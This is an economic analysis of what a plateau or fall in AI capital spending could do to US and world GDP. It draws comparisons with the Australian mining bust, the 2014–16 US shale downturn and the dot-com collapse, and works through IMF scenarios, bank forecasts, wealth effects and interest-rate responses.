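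A fall in the Australian dollar helped other industries recover. The boom had raised the real exchange rate in 2013 to 44% above what it would otherwise have been, according to a Reserve Bank estimate cited in InvestSMART's *The mining boom's final days may come quicker than expected*. This had made imports cheap and hurt manufacturers and other exporters. The currency then fell from above one US dollar in early 2013 to around 70 US cents in late 2015, which made Australian education, farm produce and hotels cheaper for foreigners.

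The Reserve Bank also cut its interest rate from 4.75% in 2011 to 1.5% in 2016, and home building rose. Lower rates helped weaken the currency, so it is hard to separate the effects of the two. Imports and export volumes probably explain why the end of the boom did so little direct damage to GDP, while the weaker currency and lower rates explain why the rest of the economy could grow.

The outcome was worse for company profits than real GDP suggests, because real GDP values ore at constant prices. If a mine ships 15% more ore at a 30% lower price, its real output rises by 15% but its revenue falls by about 20%. Foreigners owned part of the industry, so they bore some of the loss. *Implications for the Australian Economy of Strong Growth in Asia* (2013) notes that foreign owners also received some of the gains during the boom. Large mining companies had paid for much of the investment from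 their own profits, which limited the damage to Australian banks.

### US shale oil, 2014 to 2016

Oil companies stopped drilling because the price of oil fell by two thirds in real terms between June 2014 and March 2016. That complicates the comparison with AI, because cheap oil hurts drillers but helps almost everyone else. *Lower Oil Prices and the U.S. Economy* (Baumeister and Kilian, 2016) estimates these effects separately and compares them with those of the 1986 fall in oil prices. The figures below are cumulative over seven quarters, after subtracting imports.

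| Effect on US GDP | 2014–16 | 1986–87 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil investment | −0.57% | −0.43% |
| Consumer spending | +0.70% | +0.36% |
| Other business investment | +0.22% | +0.11% |
| Petroleum trade | +0.04% | −0.41% |
| Net effect | +0.39% | −0.37% |

Oil investment fell at an annual rate of 48%, or by about two thirds over the whole period. Without the windfall from cheaper fuel, this would have lowered GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year, too little to cause a recession in an economy growing at about 2%. With the windfall, average growth rose slightly, from 1.8% before oil prices fell to 2.2% afterward.

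As in Australia, production kept growing after investment fell. Output from oil and gas extraction rose 16% in 2015, while mining support services, which include drilling crews, shrank by 14%. The extra oil also explains why petroleum trade helped GDP slightly this time, whereas in 1986 domestic production fell and imports surged.

Company earnings fared worse than GDP. S&P 500 operating earnings fell by about 11% in 2015, and energy companies accounted for much of the drop. Oil and gas shares lagged the market by 28 percentage points a year. Lower drilling investment does not explain all of these losses, because cheap oil also reduced producers' revenue directly. The companies most like today's chip makers sold drilling equipment and services, and they lost business because their customers stopped investing.

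Many oil producers had borrowed heavily, and banks had often accepted oil still in the ground as collateral. When the oil price fell, the collateral lost value just as borrowers ran short of cash. Some producers pumped more oil to cover their interest payments, which pushed the price down further. Baumeister and Kilian counted 560 bankruptcies in the sector by May 2016, but found no similar rise in any of 74 other industries. Oil and gas loans made up at most 5% of lending at the major banks.

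The Federal Reserve did little to help. Its interest rate was already close to zero when the oil price fell, and it raised the rate by a quarter of a percentage point in December 2015.

### What decided the outcome

| | US IT, 2000 | Australian mining, 2013 | US oil, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment at peak | About 4% of GDP | About 8% of GDP | About 1% of GDP |
| Fall in spending | 17% in a year | More than half, over about six years | Two thirds in seven quarters |
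| What grew instead | Little in 2001 | Resource exports | Consumer spending |
| Change in interest rates | −4.75 points | −3.25 points | +0.25 points |
| Outcome | Recession | Slower growth | Slightly faster growth |

How much an economy suffered when a boom ended depended more on whether something else was growing than on the size of the boom. Australia had exports ready to replace investment, and cheaper petrol left American consumers with more to spend on other things. In 2001 share prices were falling and companies in many industries were cutting investment at once, so little else was growing to offset the decline. Lower interest rates helped Australia over several years, but the much faster cuts of 2001 came too late to prevent a recession.

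BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) points out that booms in canals, railways, electrification and the internet all ended with a fall in investment and a recession. Those are well-known busts, though, and the record looks less uniform when the Australian mining and shale booms are included. In the BIS examples, as with AI but not mining, investors were betting on a new technology whose eventual returns nobody knew.

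*The AI investment race* (2026), a BIS paper, suggests that companies competing for a few dominant positions invest about 1.5 times as much as would be efficient. In its model, larger booms end in deeper busts, especially when companies have borrowed to buy specialised equipment that few others want. Australia's experience doesn't refute this, because a mining company doesn't need a dominant position and can sell its ore even if a rival opens a larger mine.

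### Where AI is similar and where it differs

The telecom boom is the closest match to the AI boom in how companies behave. Telephone companies built competing networks for demand that nobody could forecast, and AI companies are doing much the same. Many of the telephone companies' customers also depended on investors, much as the AI labs that rent computing do today. Venture capital outside health care and biotechnology rose from $18 billion in 1998 to $98 billion in 2000, and some of that money paid for computers and network services.

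The hyperscalers have far stronger finances than the telephone companies did, although their free cash flow has now turned negative. Data centre investment also has a much higher import content than shale investment did. Baumeister and Kilian assumed that imports absorbed 15% of the fall in shale investment, while Furman assumes 75% for data centres. On those assumptions, each dollar cut from drilling directly reduced US GDP by 85 cents, while each dollar cut from data centres would reduce it by 25 cents.

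AI services could replace some of the lost growth, as ore exports did in Australia, but data centres would need much more upkeep than mines. An iron ore mine can produce for decades after its owner stops expanding it, while a data centre needs new chips every few years, so AI companies can't cut investment as far as Australian miners did and still sell more each year. Australia also sold its extra ore abroad, so every tonne counted towards GDP as an export. Much AI computing goes to American businesses, and adds to GDP only if they produce more with it.

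The fall could also come faster than in Australia. Gas projects there took many years to build, so companies kept spending on them long after starting the last ones. Data centres usually take 18 to 24 months to build, and owners can cancel or postpone server orders sooner than that.

Cheaper computing might help customers as cheap oil from the shale boom did, but the benefit would be smaller at first. Cheap oil raised consumption and other investment by about 0.9% of GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualized revenue of roughly $118 billion. Halving their prices would save existing customers worldwide $59 billion a year, or about 0.2% of US GDP, though lower prices could also lead people to use AI for much more.

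The short life of chips would help the industry work off a surplus. Suppose demand stops growing when owners have 40% more capacity than they need, and they buy nothing until the surplus has worn out.

| Equipment | Yearly wear | Time until the surplus is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived cable (assumed) | 5% | 6.6 years |
| Telephone equipment, McCarthy's rate | 15% | 2.1 years |
| AI equipment, Wachter and Wachter's rate | 25% | 1.2 years |

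Because AI equipment has a short life, a surplus of it would disappear much sooner than a surplus of cable, and replacement orders would return. That makes a long slump in investment less likely, although a surplus of buildings would last much longer. But the short life also makes losses for owners and lenders more likely, because a chip that sits idle for three years loses much of its value, whereas unused fibre could still be used when demand caught up.

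The other large difference is that fewer companies account for most of the AI spending. During the dot-com boom, nearly all the spending came from firms that used IT, while IT producers are driving the AI boom, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. In 1998, 38 of the 54 industries that McCarthy examined raised their investment relative to the equipment they already owned. Now a few companies' boards decide most of the investment. Amazon alone accounted for more than a third of what the four largest spenders invested in the third quarter of 2026. If it cut spending by a quarter, the other three would have to raise theirs by 15% to keep the four companies' total flat.

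Having few buyers can also steady spending, because a rich company may keep building through a bad year to avoid losing ground to rivals. Having many buyers did not protect the shale industry, where hundreds of producers cut back together because they all faced the same oil price. The hyperscalers don't share a single price like that, but they sell computing to some of the same AI labs, so weak sales at one large lab could lead several of them to cut spending at once.

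## Estimates of what a plateau or a fall would do to GDP

Most forecasters expect growth in AI capital spending to slow sharply by 2028, and some expect spending to level off or fall. Most estimates of the loss to US GDP growth are between 0.1 and 0.5 percentage points. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) finds a much larger loss if share prices drop at the same time.

### When spending might level off

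The analyst consensus in December 2026 was that hyperscaler spending would double from about $1 trillion in 2026 to roughly $2 trillion in 2030, with growth slowing sharply in 2027, according to Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*. These figures are well above Vanguard's, probably because they cover more companies or use later forecasts. If spending rose by an equal $250 billion each year, its growth rate would fall from 25% in 2027 to 14% in 2030, but its contribution to GDP growth would stay about the same. Most of the drag on growth would therefore come in 2027, when the yearly increase would shrink to $250 billion from the $361 billion Vanguard shows for 2026.

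JPMorgan expects AI spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, and to almost stop growing from quarter to quarter by early 2028. Its longer forecast also looks like a plateau. 央广网 reports that the bank expects the industry to add 151 gigawatts of data centres from 2027 to 2031 for $7 trillion, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, the same as its forecast for 2027. Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' spending to slow to 12% in 2028.

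The two banks' forecasts may be closer than they look, because JPMorgan's is for quarters and Morgan Stanley's is for the whole year. Suppose companies spend $300 billion, $340 billion, $370 billion and $390 billion in the four quarters of 2027, then hold spending at $390 billion a quarter. They would spend $1,560 billion in 2028, 11% more than in 2027, even though quarterly spending didn't rise during 2028.

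Forecasters disagree more about 2027. Goldman Sachs expects hyperscaler spending to grow 50%, while Entext, a London research firm, expects about 25%. From a base of about $800 billion, those rates mean increases of $400 billion and $200 billion. The yearly increase would still be rising in 2027 on Goldman's forecast, but on Entext's it would have peaked in 2026, along with AI's contribution to GDP growth.

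UBS also put that peak in 2026. In July, the bank forecast that spending would rise 76% to $673 billion in 2026, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Those rates imply increases of about $290 billion, $170 billion and $50 billion.

Capital Economics, the most pessimistic of these forecasters, expects AI investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and to fall by about 10% in 2028.

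| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | What peaks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July | +25% | +6% | Yearly increase, 2026 |
| Entext | about +25% | n/a | Yearly increase, 2026 |
| Consensus, in Apollo | Much slower growth | Still rising | Growth rate, 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley | n/a | +12% | Yearly increase, probably 2027 |
| JPMorgan | Nearly double | Almost flat by early in the year | Level, early 2028 |
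| Capital Economics | Slower growth | about −10% | Level, 2027 |
| Goldman Sachs, December | +56% | +50% | No plateau before 2029 |

The Goldman row uses its forecast for global AI infrastructure, which is broader than its hyperscaler forecast.

Some large buyers outside the United States are already reconsidering their plans. Alibaba said it might lower its goal of building more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide, and Tencent is assessing how efficiently it could use its AI spending in 2028.

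### How far earlier forecasts fell short

Forecasters have repeatedly expected AI capital spending to slow sooner than it did, as analysts did in autumn 2025. Goldman's January 2026 assumption about spending from 2025 to 2027 was about a third too low, judging by Vanguard's later figures.

By October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, 7–10% more than UBS had forecast in July. UBS's growth rates imply spending of about $840 billion in 2027, while the consensus in Vanguard's series is now $1.1 trillion.

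This record is a reason to expect the slowdown later than forecast, but a later fall would start from a higher level of spending and so remove more dollars. Forecasters can also fail to predict a fall, as happened with the Federal Reserve's model of IT investment in 2001.

### Estimates for the United States

Neil Shearing, chief economist at Capital Economics, estimates that a pullback in AI investment could take about 0.3 percentage points off US growth, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). His colleague Vicky Redwood estimates that the 10% fall the firm expects in 2028 could take off 0.1 points.

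Redwood's and Shearing's estimates may describe the same event measured from different starting points. Goldman's forecasts imply that AI investment in the United States will rise by about $270 billion in 2027, from 1.8% to 2.5% of GDP. If 75% of the increase is spent on imports, it adds about 0.2 percentage points to GDP growth. A plateau in 2028 would remove those 0.2 points, and a 10% fall would remove them and subtract about 0.06 more. After such a fall, AI's contribution to growth in 2028 would be slightly below zero, close to Redwood's figure, but growth would be nearly 0.3 points lower than the year before, close to Shearing's. Capital Economics may have reached its estimates in another way, but they are consistent with the contribution formula.

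Traders Union's *AI-related capital spending slowdown could weigh on GDP, Ernie Tedeschi notes* reports the economist's view that a slowdown could cut US growth from 2% to between 1.5% and 1.75%, a headwind but not a catastrophe. The smaller loss, 0.25 percentage points, is about what the calculation above gives for a plateau or a modest fall. A loss of 0.5 points would require a larger cut in spending, a smaller share of that spending going to imports, or some damage to the rest of the economy. The report doesn't give his method, so we can't tell which of these he has in mind.

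Capital Economics gives three reasons why it doesn't expect a recession. Data centres take a long time to build, so work on current projects can continue after companies scale back new plans. Much of the hardware comes from abroad. And technology companies have hired few people during the boom, so there are few jobs to cut. The forecast depends on businesses and households continuing to buy more AI services. Stephen Brown, the firm's chief North America economist, lists falling share prices, tighter financing and restrictions on data centres as risks.

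The firm includes the first of those risks in its forecast, which has the S&P 500 ending 2027 at 17% below its peak. If households' shares fell by 17% from their mid-2026 value, households would lose about $10 trillion. Consumption would fall by 0.3% of GDP if households cut spending by 1 cent for each dollar lost, the lowest estimate of the wealth effect described earlier, and by 0.9% if they cut it by 2.7 cents. Either Shearing's figure of 0.3 points excludes most of this fall in consumption, or the firm expects that households will hardly react.

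### The IMF's scenarios

The IMF published three scenarios for AI in October 2026. *专访IMF研究部世界经济主管* (葛, 2026) describes them alongside an interview with Deniz Igan, an economist in the IMF's research department. Each scenario gives GDP relative to the IMF's baseline, its main forecast.

| Scenario | What happens | World GDP against baseline | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong payoff | Faster adoption of AI raises productivity by 0.8% over ten years, two thirds of it in the first five | +0.6% by 2029 | Little extra inflation |
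| Capacity bottleneck | Asian suppliers can't keep up, hardware prices soar and productivity gains come late | +0.2% by 2029 | US inflation 0.4 points higher by 2028, Federal Reserve's rate about 0.7 points higher |
| Market correction | Productivity gains fail to arrive, US shares fall 20% and credit tightens | −1.1% by 2028 | US GDP −1.8%, Asian GDP −1.7% |

These are differences in the level of GDP, not yearly growth rates, and the charts in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) present the scenarios the same way. The IMF's baseline forecast is for US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026). If 2028 were similar and the 1.8% loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, the economy would still grow about 1.4% in each of those years. If the whole loss came in 2028, growth that year would be about 0.5%, and output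 could easily shrink for a few quarters.

Sources give different figures for the worst case. 凤凰网, a Chinese news site citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that it would cut world growth in 2028 by up to 1.3 percentage points. Igan and the Thai news site posttoday (2026) put the loss at 1.1% of world GDP by that year. Both figures could be right if world GDP were about 0.2% above the baseline in 2027, before the correction. Otherwise, Igan's figure is safer because it comes directly from the IMF.

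In a milder IMF scenario, companies reverse their AI investment and households lose wealth. By 2028, world GDP is up to 0.4% lower, investment is 1.3% lower and consumption is 0.6% lower (葛, 2026, *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*). In percentage terms, the fall in GDP is less than a third of the fall in investment.

The IMF's estimates exclude the effects of an ordinary slowdown, because its baseline already assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate, according to Associated Press' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). If AI spending only grew more slowly, as most forecasters expect, the baseline would already include much of the effect. The IMF presents the scenarios as possibilities rather than forecasts and doesn't say which is most likely.

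In January 2026 the IMF had estimated that a fall in AI investment and technology shares would take 0.4 percentage points off world growth that year, according to Financial News (2026). The 1.1% loss in the October scenario is nearly three times as large, partly because it has until 2028 to build up. The boom had also grown between the two estimates, so there was more to lose.

### Who loses in a market correction

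In the IMF's market correction scenario, the United States loses slightly more than Asia, although most of the equipment in American data centres comes from Asia. Capital Economics, by contrast, thinks Taiwan and South Korea are more likely to suffer. The difference is probably due to share prices. Although Asian factories lose most of the work when companies order fewer servers, a fall in American share prices mainly reduces the wealth of American households.

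Asian exporters would still be badly hurt. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and the boom has hidden weak consumption in several Asian economies. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the IMF raised its growth forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand because of AI investment. Those forecasts would be the first to be lowered again.

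European share prices have tended to move less with AI shares than Asian share prices have. But foreign investors bought far more shares in America's big AI companies between 2022 and 2026, so European savers would lose money if those shares fell, even if European companies were unaffected.

Bondholders are also more exposed than before. Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds has risen from less than 1% to 10% in two years. She says events such as disappointing revenue at AI developers, cyberattacks and incidents involving frontier models could damage confidence. In a severe case, losses could spread through the industry because its companies invest in, lend to and buy from one another.

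### Why the range is so wide

The estimates range from 0.1 points of growth to 1.8% of GDP, mainly because they assume different shocks. The next table starts with a plateau and works up to a market crash, using the figures above for US AI investment and imports.

| Step | Added loss (% of US GDP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending stops growing | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| It falls by 10% instead | 0.06 | 0.3 |
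| The multiplier is 1.5 instead of 1 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| Share prices also fall 20% and stay there | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The drop in share prices accounts for nearly three quarters of the total and is the least certain part of the estimate. The 1.1% is based on the assumption that households cut spending by 2.7 cents for each dollar they lose, but published estimates of the wealth effect would put the figure anywhere from 0.4% to 2%. The total is close to the IMF's 1.8%, but the two are only roughly comparable because the IMF's baseline already includes some slowdown and its scenario adds tighter credit and weaker productivity.

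Imports matter more in the first two rows. If they absorbed half of AI spending instead of three quarters, the loss from a 10% fall would rise from about 0.3% to 0.5%. That is close to the top of Tedeschi's range, even if share prices didn't fall.

The table leaves out credit stress, which is hard to quantify. Athanasios Vamvakidis, deputy director of the IMF's monetary and capital markets department, thinks the first fall in AI shares might not spread to other shares, because investors have so far priced them separately. But he expects a second round, in which weaker spending would lower profits elsewhere, lenders would charge risky borrowers more, and investors would sell other risky assets. The economy would then weaken further.

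Economists who expect a mild slowdown therefore don't necessarily disagree with the IMF. Most of them are estimating what happens when companies stop increasing their server purchases. The IMF's worst case also assumes that investors decide AI won't pay off. A plateau caused by weak demand would probably change investors' minds about AI, but one caused by a shortage of chips or electricity might not.

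### How much interest rates could help

Central banks usually respond to a slowdown by cutting interest rates, but in late 2026 the Federal Reserve was raising them. The IMF does not expect US core inflation, which excludes food and energy, to return to 2% until mid-2028. Vamvakidis said that central banks would stay focused on inflation unless the shock pushed prices down. He also saw little room for governments to spend more or cut taxes.

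A rule that the economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 gives a sense of how much the Fed might do:

interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which GDP is above or below what the economy can sustainably produce. If inflation is 3% and the gap is zero, the rule gives an interest rate of 5.5%.

| Loss of GDP | Inflation | Interest rate under the rule |
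|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 5.5% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 5.35% |
| 1.8% | 3% | 4.6% |
| 1.8% | 2% | 3.1% |

The Fed doesn't follow this rule mechanically, but the rule shows why a mild AI slowdown would lead to little monetary easing. A loss of 0.3% of GDP implies a cut of less than a quarter point, and the Fed could provide that much easing by skipping a planned rise. After the weak jobs report of 4 December, traders still expected two quarter-point rises in 2027, so the Fed could ease by half a point relative to those expectations by leaving rates unchanged.

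In a crash, the interest-rate response would depend mostly on inflation. If GDP fell 1.8% below its sustainable level but inflation stayed at 3%, the rule would lower the rate by 0.9 percentage points. If inflation also fell to 2%, the rule would lower the rate by 2.4 points.

An AI slump would probably reduce inflation somewhat. Igan points out that economies with both an AI boom and high commodity prices have two sources of inflation, so the end of the boom would remove one. Computer and memory prices, which shortages have pushed up, could fall quickly. In the IMF's bottleneck scenario, scarce hardware adds 0.4 points to US inflation, which suggests that cheaper hardware would lower inflation by only a limited amount. Oil prices, which AI barely affects, would matter more for the rest of inflation.

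The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, has argued that AI can raise the economy's productive capacity without necessarily raising inflation. If he is right, the Fed has more room to cut interest rates when demand weakens. But in the IMF's market-correction scenario, the productivity gains don't arrive, so the Fed would lose this argument for lower rates when the economy needed them.

Rate cuts also take time to work. The Fed cut rates by 4.75 points in 2001, which didn't prevent a recession but may have shortened it. Lower rates would help housing most, which has been weak, and hyperscalers less, because their spending depends more on demand for computing. Lower rates would also support share prices by reducing the return investors require. If the wealth effect is the main source of damage, that support could matter more than any effect on investment.

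### Projects already under way

Unfinished projects would spread the loss over time. Suppose data centres take two years to build, with costs spread evenly over that period, and companies start $100 billion of projects each quarter. Construction spending is then also $100 billion a quarter. If companies cut new starts to $60 billion, spending falls by only $5 billion each quarter for two years, because seven eighths of the work in the first quarter comes from earlier projects.

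| Year after the cut | Average quarterly spending ($bn) | Change from the year before ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5 | −12.5 |
| 2 | 67.5 | −20 |
| 3 | 60 | −7.5 |

A 40% cut in starts reduces spending by 12.5% in the first year, and the largest drop comes in the second. This delay doesn't reduce the total loss, but it gives other industries and the Federal Reserve more time to respond.

This protects US GDP more than world AI spending, because companies can cancel server orders faster than they can abandon a half-finished building, and American workers do most of the construction. It offers less protection if lenders stop paying out loans or governments halt construction. In November 2026, Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, was seeking a pause on new data centres, according to EconoTimes. A pause that covers only new projects would let current work continue for a year or more before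 having its full effect.

### Workers and electricity for other uses

A plateau frees hardly any workers, because companies keep building as many data centres as before and just stop adding workers. Other builders gain workers when data centre construction falls.

A 10% cut from 17 gigawatts a year would reduce spending on buildings and power equipment by about $22 billion, or 0.07% of GDP. It would also free about 22,000 workers, based on the earlier estimate that one gigawatt takes 13,000 worker-years on site. If those workers moved to equally productive jobs, most of the direct loss from the 10% fall would disappear. Electricians and pipefitters could find work quickly while contractors are short of staff. But some would have to move from remote sites, and house builders would hire more of them only if people could afford to buy houses at current interest rates.

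How much other investment would come back depends on how much of it AI had displaced. Goldman thinks AI borrowing displaced $10 billion, and recovering that would add only 0.03% to GDP. The upper limit on the gain, based on Furman's figures, is 0.7%.

Electricity would help least in the short run. Data centres would still use more power during a plateau, since companies would keep opening new ones. A 10% cut in construction would leave about 1.7 gigawatts of new supply for other users each year. Factories in regions with long waits for a connection would benefit, but they would take time to build. Household electricity prices would fall sooner, though the gain would be small unless construction fell much further.

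### Other sources of growth

Earlier investment booms ended more gently when something else was growing, and cheaper oil could help again. The IMF assumes that the Strait of Hormuz, which the war in the Middle East has closed, will reopen in March 2027. It estimates that the closure reduced world growth in 2026 by about 0.3 percentage points, after allowing for other supplies. It forecasts that the average oil price will fall from about $96 a barrel in 2026 to $87 in 2027, a much smaller drop than the one that helped American consumers after 2014.

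If the strait reopens on time, the recovery would come before the AI slowdown that most forecasters expect in 2028. The recovery would help actual growth, but it wouldn't reduce the losses in the IMF's scenarios, because the IMF's baseline already includes it. If the strait stayed closed, households would have less to spend on other things, and inflation would make it harder for the Federal Reserve to cut rates.

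The use of AI could replace the growth lost when AI investment stops rising. Georgieva writes that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. If US growth rose by the same amount, the gain would more than offset the 0.3 points in Shearing's estimate. But Georgieva warns that technological change usually takes time. If spending levelled off in 2028 and the gains didn't come until the 2030s, growth could be weaker for several years in between.
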